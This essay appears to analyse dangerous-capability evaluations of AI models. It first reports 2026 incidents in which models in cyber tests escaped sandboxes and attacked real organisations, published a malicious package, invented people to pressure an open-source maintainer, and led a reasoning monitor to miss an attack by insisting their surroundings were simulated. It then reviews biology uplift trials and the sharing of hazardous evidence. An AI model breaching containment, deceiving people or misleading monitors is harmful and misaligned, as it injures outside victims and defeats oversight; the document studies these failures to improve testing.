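By then, some tests had already reached real systems, which undermined the other supposed advantage of cyber tests, that they have no victims. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth.

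In all four, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge that Irregular had built. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models went on to break into real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
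- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it collected from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January, months before the others.

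Anthropic's first search missed the January case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Other developers had similar cases. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed one (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported one at Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

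AISI also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including ten in which a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert humans.

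The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test itself, and the institute noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Bad test design was part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave real people alone, because testers had not previously thought it necessary. But neither fault fully explains what happened, since some models went outside the exercise even when they had the instructions to solve it properly.

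### The pause and the new controls

AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing at the end of September, after making the three changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and network controls restrict what a model can reach. Monitoring runs during each test and can flag or block actions that go beyond the task. AISI also reviews the design of its tests, including whether each task can be solved in the intended way.

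In a later post, AISI (2026) gives the principle behind the changes, which is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The earlier tests did not meet this strict standard. Anthropic's and AISI's tests depended partly on the model choosing to stay within the exercise, and OpenAI's isolated environment failed even though it was meant to work without the model's cooperation.

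Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen did well, but one that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's persistent, repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to treat them as simulated.

### What an accident proves

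An attack on a practice network doesn't show whether a real organisation would have noticed it. In the first three Anthropic incidents, Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything. The attacks were mostly basic, though, and exploited weaknesses such as weak passwords. They prove that a model can break into a poorly protected organisation without help, which the results on The Last Ones had already made likely.

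OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of skill, because the model first had to defeat barriers that people had built to contain it. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called it more of a containment story than an attacker story. That is fair as advice to companies, whose usual defences still matter, but it seems too dismissive of what the model did, since breaking out of a sealed environment is itself a successful attack.

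Accidents also provide evidence about what a model is willing to do. Planned tests mostly can't, because a model that attacks a practice network is doing what its testers asked. A model that invents people to deceive a stranger has gone well beyond what they asked, and nobody designed the test to find out whether it would.

But it is hard to establish what the model thought it was doing. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making the surroundings look more real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the proof that they were real was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the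 model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence to suit its task.

Researchers at AISI reached a similar view of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise any model's attack could be dismissed if its output included a claim that the setting was not real.

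Accidents are also poor evidence because they usually consist of a few runs, under conditions nobody chose, with nothing to compare them to. Anthropic at first took the research model that stopped its attack as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when its researchers reran the episode from different points, the model continued attacking most of the time, so the good behaviour may have been luck.

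Controlled repeats are more informative about trends, and the trends are mixed. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These repeats are simulations, so a model's claim to be in a simulation is correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its figures to the real world.

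Outsiders also have trouble checking an accident. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript but in July withheld the others to protect the victims. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no model to sell and was reporting its own mistake. A company would also be taking a risk by lying, because the victims could contradict it. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent AI testing organisation, see the transcripts and interview its staff. METR's findings should count for more than anything Anthropic publishes about itself, but readers still won't be able to check the claim themselves, as anyone can with a repaired flaw.

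This evidence came from harm to victims who had not agreed to take part. Nobody could justify repeating such an incident on purpose, so it can't become a method of testing.

### Realism and containment

Testing a model offline can also make it look safer than it is. Attackers use the internet to download tools and look things up, so a model without access may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a criminal.

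This drawback matters mainly when testers are trying to rule a capability out. If a model takes over a network from inside a sealed environment, the lack of internet access makes the result more impressive. Zero Energy came out two months after AISI tightened its controls, and its result was still very clear. Testers could therefore start with a sealed environment and consider giving the model limited access to particular tools and sites only if it fails.

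A realistic range can also confuse the model about what is real. Testers fill their ranges with plausible companies so that the results will apply to ordinary networks. Anthropic points out that a target's realistic appearance is therefore not by itself a clear sign that it lies outside the exercise. A model used to convincing fakes has some reason to mistake a real company for a fake one. Clear instructions about which systems are in bounds would help, without making the range much less realistic. Anthropic thinks such instructions might have kept its models off the internet altogether.

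Testers can close the largest remaining gap in the range results without endangering anyone, by hiring people to defend the simulated network. In April, AISI said that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and a live response to attacks. Deception is harder to test because a volunteer who has agreed to be deceived is already on guard. The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to fool did not know that a test was under way.

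## Biology: tests that stop short of the harmful act

The biological equivalent of an attack on a practice network would be to have someone try to make a biological weapon with the model's help. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop such weapons, many countries make it a crime for anyone, and the attempt would endanger the people involved and everyone near them. It also wouldn't settle how dangerous the model's help is, because that depends on what the weapon would do to a population, which nobody can test without victims.

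Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, from exams to harmless laboratory work. The tasks most similar to the harmful act take months to run, so companies mostly rely on quicker ones just before releasing a model.

### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, is an exam about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question gives several statements, and the test-taker must mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. Expert virologists average about 22%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, as Luca Righetti recounts in a post for METR.

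This knowledge is relevant because someone whose experiment has failed needs such advice. But a model's exam score is not evidence that a person could obtain the materials, equip a laboratory, follow the advice without practical experience, or notice when the advice was wrong.

Exams were more useful when models scored below experts because, as Righetti explains, companies could use those scores to help rule out serious risk. Models now beat the experts on most of these exams, usually within months of a new one appearing.

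*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on practical computer work rather than on answering questions. Each model works by itself, using standard biology software and writing instructions for laboratory robots. The paper compares eight leading models with human experts, using 175 hours of expert work, and reports that the models matched or exceeded the experts. It also includes a laboratory check of one task, which is valuable because a design can pass the benchmark's grading and still fail in a real experiment.

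### Novices at a computer

A model that beats experts could still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of tasks, with either a choice of several AI models or only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

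Novices got about 5% of answers right without AI and just over 17% with it, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. This is a large gain, but novices with AI were still wrong about five times in six. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of answers that are right.

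On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison slightly favors the novices.

On most tests, the best model alone did better than novices using AI. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%. The novices mostly didn't add to what the model knew, and often failed to get that knowledge out of it. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people contribute more on open-ended tasks. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so the exception may not mean much.

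AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long design exercise in virology. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Everyone had received the key published paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the help a model could have added. If they are right, part of a model's value to a novice is finding the right source, which an experienced person could do without one. The result isn't very reliable, though, because the team accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

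Nearly 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, which is evidence about whether models will comply rather than what they can do.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Their study can't show this because it took place entirely on a computer. They call what happens in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

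### Novices in a laboratory

Harmless laboratory work is the closest safe proxy for the harmful act. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a routine procedure 79 times as efficient. Another laboratory could try to repeat this physical result. But it shows how much a model can add to a working laboratory, whereas most of the public worry has been about people who have never worked in one.

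The main evidence on novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026). Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran this hands-on trial with 153 participants over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on trials, including a pilot among staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had about ten participants or fewer.

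Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. About half were studying or had studied a biological subject, so they were not a random sample of the public. An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

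The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions for reaching it, and they could try as often as they liked. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Before work began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

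| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value in the first row means that if AI made no difference, a trial like this would produce a result at least as favourable to AI about 76% of the time. So the trial provides no evidence that AI helped people finish the core tasks.

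The other results tend to favour the AI group. People with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had reached that stage. The result in the last row of the table is statistically significant, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people.

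### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI either cutting the novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

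Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that 153 participants would have been enough to detect. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which made the trial much too small. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

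With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A trial would need roughly 550 to 600 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Giving people more time or choosing tasks that more of them can finish would also help, and would probably be cheaper.

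Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.3. This suggests that AI probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and is unlikely to have more than tripled the typical novice's chances on a single task. But Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, and it relies on assumptions about how the tasks resemble one another.

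The participants' experience also suggests that AI helped modestly. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. For one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing.

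The work was easier than it would be for an attacker in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. It was harder in others, since participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for help. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much difference AI made under these conditions than of how likely a real attempt would be to succeed.

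### How much the result changed people's minds

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known. They were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual result, at 30% and 40%.

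The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The trial was the largest of its kind and its result was surprising, but the median estimate fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A dramatic result in the other direction would not have changed the estimate much either. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that a later trial found 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, roughly double. Respondents were cautious partly because success at harmless tasks is only indirect evidence that someone could build a weapon. They must also have considered intent, because many more people could become able to cause an outbreak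 without many more wanting to.

The estimates moved closer together, but the trial may not be the only reason, because the respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again.

### Righetti's lessons

Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. He thinks the result is very informative, partly because it gave experts an agreed figure for what novices can do without AI, but his post is mostly about the limits of such trials.

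Large trials like this one are too slow for the decisions they are supposed to inform. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models appeared while this trial was running. Setting it up took four people more than a year. The cost of $1.9 million was less of an obstacle, and Righetti puts the cost of one of the leading biology benchmarks higher, at $2.9 million. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies apply to every model.

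His proposal depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. A developer accepts a few months of higher risk, and can then tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than the quick tests suggested. A developer that has published the model's files can't tighten them later.

Righetti also warns that a trial may understate what a model could do for someone who uses it well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might be the easiest way to ask what went wrong. Outsiders may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation, but those who used it more did not necessarily use it well.

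The trial studied only novices. Righetti thinks a study of expert teams attempting something new is essential but much harder to arrange. Experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and the work needs closer oversight because it might produce something dangerous.

### The sceptics and the worried

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues found that much of the research on the risk was speculative or limited in its methods, and that the available evidence did not point to an immediate danger from the models of the time. The laboratory trial fits this sceptical view fairly well. Models that outscored virologists on written tests made little measurable difference to how beginners performed in the laboratory, and the virologists who expected otherwise were wrong.

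The case for concern relies on the computer-based results and on how quickly models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, considers Zhang and colleagues' findings alongside the laboratory trial and calls the evidence mixed. The trial had ended more than a year earlier, but it was still the review's evidence on novices in a laboratory, and no newer trial of that kind seems to have appeared. The models used in the trial are several generations old. Nobody knows what the same trial would find with the models of December 2026, though the forecasters, once they knew the first result, expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026.

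Much of the disagreement is about what stops novices. Sceptics tend to stress manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. The trial supports this argument less than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. On the harder task where the models recommended the wrong materials, novices needed correct technical information, which models have become better at providing. *ABC-Bench* found that models matched experts at related work on a computer.

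That doesn't show that today's models would help novices to finish. A person can have the right design and still fail to carry it out, as many in the trial did at later stages. But it makes the 2025 result a poor guide to 2026, and both sceptics and worried experts should want the trial repeated.

### Experts and the higher threshold

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of Anthropic's decisions, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise need.

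In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the report published with that model in September, gives the same judgement with some uncertainty. Later that month, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2.

When a company "treats" a model as having a capability, it is deciding which safeguards to apply, and it can do this without having shown that the model has the capability. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It offers Mythos 5.2 to the public as Fable 5.2, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version.

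No exam can settle whether a model is below CB-2, because the question is what experts could do with it. Anthropic therefore asks experts to plan a difficult project with the model's help and has graders assess the plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results for the newest model. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

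The model seems to save experts a great deal of time, but it still doesn't lead them to a plan that graders find convincing. Anthropic found it strong at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were really new and which details mattered. The time savings are uncertain because the 15 days is a grader's estimate and the participants were guessing how they would have done without help. Neither figure comes from a measured comparison with a group that had no model.

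Teams reported serious practical problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model. Better tools might therefore raise the low feasibility scores without any change in the model, as better scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo in security tests.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these reports, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2. He objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without explaining what score would have changed its decision. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the company judges that the improvement is not enough. He expects that a model will eventually overcome the weaknesses that now limit these plans, and he isn't convinced that the present method "will catch that day in advance".

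His worry is reasonable, because sudden advances do happen, as the Zero Energy results showed in cybersecurity. That advance was obvious because a model either controls the network or doesn't. A similar advance in biology might appear as a rise in the average feasibility score from 3 to 5, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether a 5 is dangerous.

The tests are also hard to repeat. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends heavily on exercises involving people, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026. Outsiders can't rerun an exercise that needs dozens of specialists, and MCNAIR urges independent assessment. Even the expert trials cover only planning, and none shows whether experts with a model would get further in a laboratory than experts without one. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting a study of that question now.

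Anthropic could answer part of Mowshowitz's objection by stating before each test what score would put a model over the threshold. Outsiders would still need to know what the graders count as feasible, but explaining that in detail could help someone write a feasible plan.

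## Biology: sharing evidence that is too hazardous to publish

Anthropic's graders can't explain their standards in full, and the same difficulty affects most evidence about biological weapons. Suppose a developer's sound test shows that its model gives excellent help with a dangerous project. A virologist who doubts the result will want to know which pathogen was involved, what the model advised at each difficult step, and why the graders thought the advice would work. Someone planning an attack would want the same details, and no patch will make them harmless later. Even a hash commitment would be of little use, because revealing the document might never be safe.

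Companies and governments have therefore looked for ways to show the evidence to only some people. The arrangements differ mainly in who sees the evidence, and so in who ends up convinced.

### What companies leave out

Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, also called model reports. A company can black out the hazardous parts and publish the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the pathogen's name is removed from a sample question and notes such as "approx. 600 words" replace the instructions in the answer. A reader can see that the task demanded a long technical plan and was of about average difficulty for the test, but can't tell whether the answer was any good.

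Companies have often published less than this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but none included a sample question from any chemical or biological benchmark. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to make plans.

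Some of the missing details had nothing to do with security. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores with its earlier models' scores but not with human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

OpenAI reported the same score on the Virology Capabilities Test, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one right answer per question. In the test's recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Correcting the scores didn't require anyone to reveal a dangerous fact. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for the 2026 reports, so it's unclear how much has improved.

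### Deciding who sees what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of AI developers, has proposed rules for what to share. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three levels:

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the general method, a harmless or redacted sample task, the main findings, the study's limitations |
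| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | A full description of the feared attack, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results |
| 3 | The developer and others directly responsible for safeguards | Specific ways to exploit a particular model, private test data, training data |

Most of the people who are convinced are in the second tier. A sceptical biologist can join that tier only if they are "trusted", and the companies presumably decide who qualifies.

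Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted to make public the methods that testers use to draw out a model's abilities, but there was no consensus, so the details went into the second tier. Outside readers can't interpret a low score without them.

The tiers also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a company should be more open than usual when it claims that a model lacks a capability. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company may publish little more than an overall risk level. I think this is right for security, but it means that the public sees less evidence for more serious findings. In software, by contrast, the most serious findings can become the best documented once maintainers have fixed the flaws.

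The Forum allows companies to share one kind of secret more widely. A company can release a method of exploiting a particular model once it has fixed the vulnerability, or after a set period such as 12 months.

McCaslin and colleagues offer a different remedy, a standard called STREAM with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They refined it with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. They ask a company to state how many questions the test had, how it checked the grading, which safeguards were active and how well people did. The company should also state what score would rule a capability in or out, and whether it chose that score before running the test.

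When a detail is too hazardous to publish, a company can still use it as evidence by showing it to an independent reviewer, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. That is an improvement if the reviewer is competent and has no commercial interest in the result, but confirming that it has seen the withheld material doesn't mean the reviewer supports the company's conclusion.

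### Testers with security clearance

Government institutes can run their own tests as well as read the withheld pages. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST (2026) explained that month that its agreements with developers support testing in classified settings, and that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from across the government can take part.

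Britain's AISI has said it got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies.

In principle, this resolves the dilemma, because an expert with access to secret knowledge of weapons can judge whether a model's advice would work without revealing anything to an attacker. Officials who read the full results may be entirely convinced.

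Everyone else reads a sentence in a newspaper and can't tell from it whether the instructions were correct, whether a beginner could follow them, or whether they went beyond what is available in a library. AISI has said it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. It had tested more than 30 models by the time it released *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and until then it had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

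How much an official announcement should persuade readers depends on how much they trust the institute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sceptic puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%. She thinks the institute would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the announcement raises her estimate to about 14%. A second sceptic also starts at 5%, but he suspects the institute of exaggerating to protect its budget and thinks it would make the announcement either way, so his estimate stays at 5%. The two now disagree, and further announcements from the same institute are unlikely to bring them together.

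Private evaluators can reduce the problem a little. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risk, also withholds hazardous material but promises to tell readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but have no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs. It says it discloses this and never lets the funding depend on its findings.

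### A biological weakness that people could repair

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project is the closest biology has come to coordinated disclosure. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that AI protein-design software had exposed a weakness in how DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous material. The companies had been working on the problem for a long time before anyone outside the project could read about it.

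Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team handled the finding:

1. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, the researchers came across the problem. A small group at the workshop agreed that it was biology's equivalent of a zero-day vulnerability.
2. The team worked in confidence for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Together they studied the weakness and built repairs.
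3. The companies installed the repairs, and the team held back publication until most of the industry had them.
4. The paper appeared on 2 October 2025, without the most sensitive data and code.

The team asked government agencies and international biosecurity organisations what to leave out. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted as little published as possible.

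The compromise was to hand the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their name, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. The editors of Science accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had done so.

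This process convinced more people than any system card could. The screening companies could test the finding on their own products and had some commercial reason to dispute it, but they changed their software instead. Vetted scientists can check the work, while everyone else has to rely on the journal and the companies' response, which is still much better than relying on Microsoft alone.

The project demonstrated a gap in screening, but the claim that somebody could use that gap to cause harm still rests on inference. In an earlier paper on the work, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the team explained that it used computer measures to judge which designs were likely to work. Those measures could not confirm that the proteins would work, and making dangerous ones to find out would have created the hazard the team was trying to reduce.

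The project could copy the methods of software security because what needed repairing was software. If a developer found that its model could coach a beginner through making a known weapon, it could strengthen that model's safeguards, but other models might soon give the same advice. Vetted access to the evidence would still be possible, but it would need a custodian with long-term funding and a committee willing to admit critics as well as colleagues. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes a similar approach for the tools themselves. NTI, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, wants stricter checks for riskier tools and warns that security has to be balanced against fair access for scientists.

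### What misuse on a company's platform proves

AI companies also have evidence that no test can produce, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no private firm had published such evidence before.

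The first case began when Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, could have contributed to vaccines or made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The platform's developer later set it up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

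The filters had mixed effects in the other cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones. The company judged the help mostly clerical. A customer of another reseller got Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The last two cases involved compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The filters did little to hinder this work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

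Anthropic couldn't establish what any of this research was for. It describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm. The scientists themselves may not have known the purpose of their work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic therefore withheld the names of institutions and countries, since identifying the scientists could endanger them.

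The cases are good evidence that scientists linked to states that worry Anthropic want its models enough to evade its controls. The cases are much weaker evidence of a dangerous capability. Nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude, so Anthropic's statements about uplift are estimates. Where a filter works, there is no outcome to observe. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

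A lack of such cases wouldn't prove much either. A careful user can make each request look harmless, so Anthropic is more likely to catch clumsy users than skilled ones.

Anthropic treats the cases as evidence of concerning research and evasion, not as a sign that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. The press coverage was more dramatic, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggested that these might be the most worrisome threats in the report.

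Outsiders can do little to check either reading. For the cyberattacks in the same report, Anthropic published the names of malicious programs and other technical traces that defenders can look for on their own networks. It published nothing comparable for biology, though it shared findings from the first case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. A scientist whom Anthropic had wrongly suspected would also struggle to correct the mistake in public. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters companies were in an uncomfortable position when they had to make such judgements without democratic oversight, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

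### What better reporting can repair

Except for the Paraphrase Project and some of the government tests, almost all of this evidence depends on trusting the developer. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that nothing holds companies to account for running their tests well or interpreting them properly. It gives an example from outside biology in which no one had to lie to produce a low score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

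Some companies in other industries have lied. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which for years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. But anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, whereas only a small circle of people can get both an unreleased model that lacks safeguards and a private set of questions about weapons.

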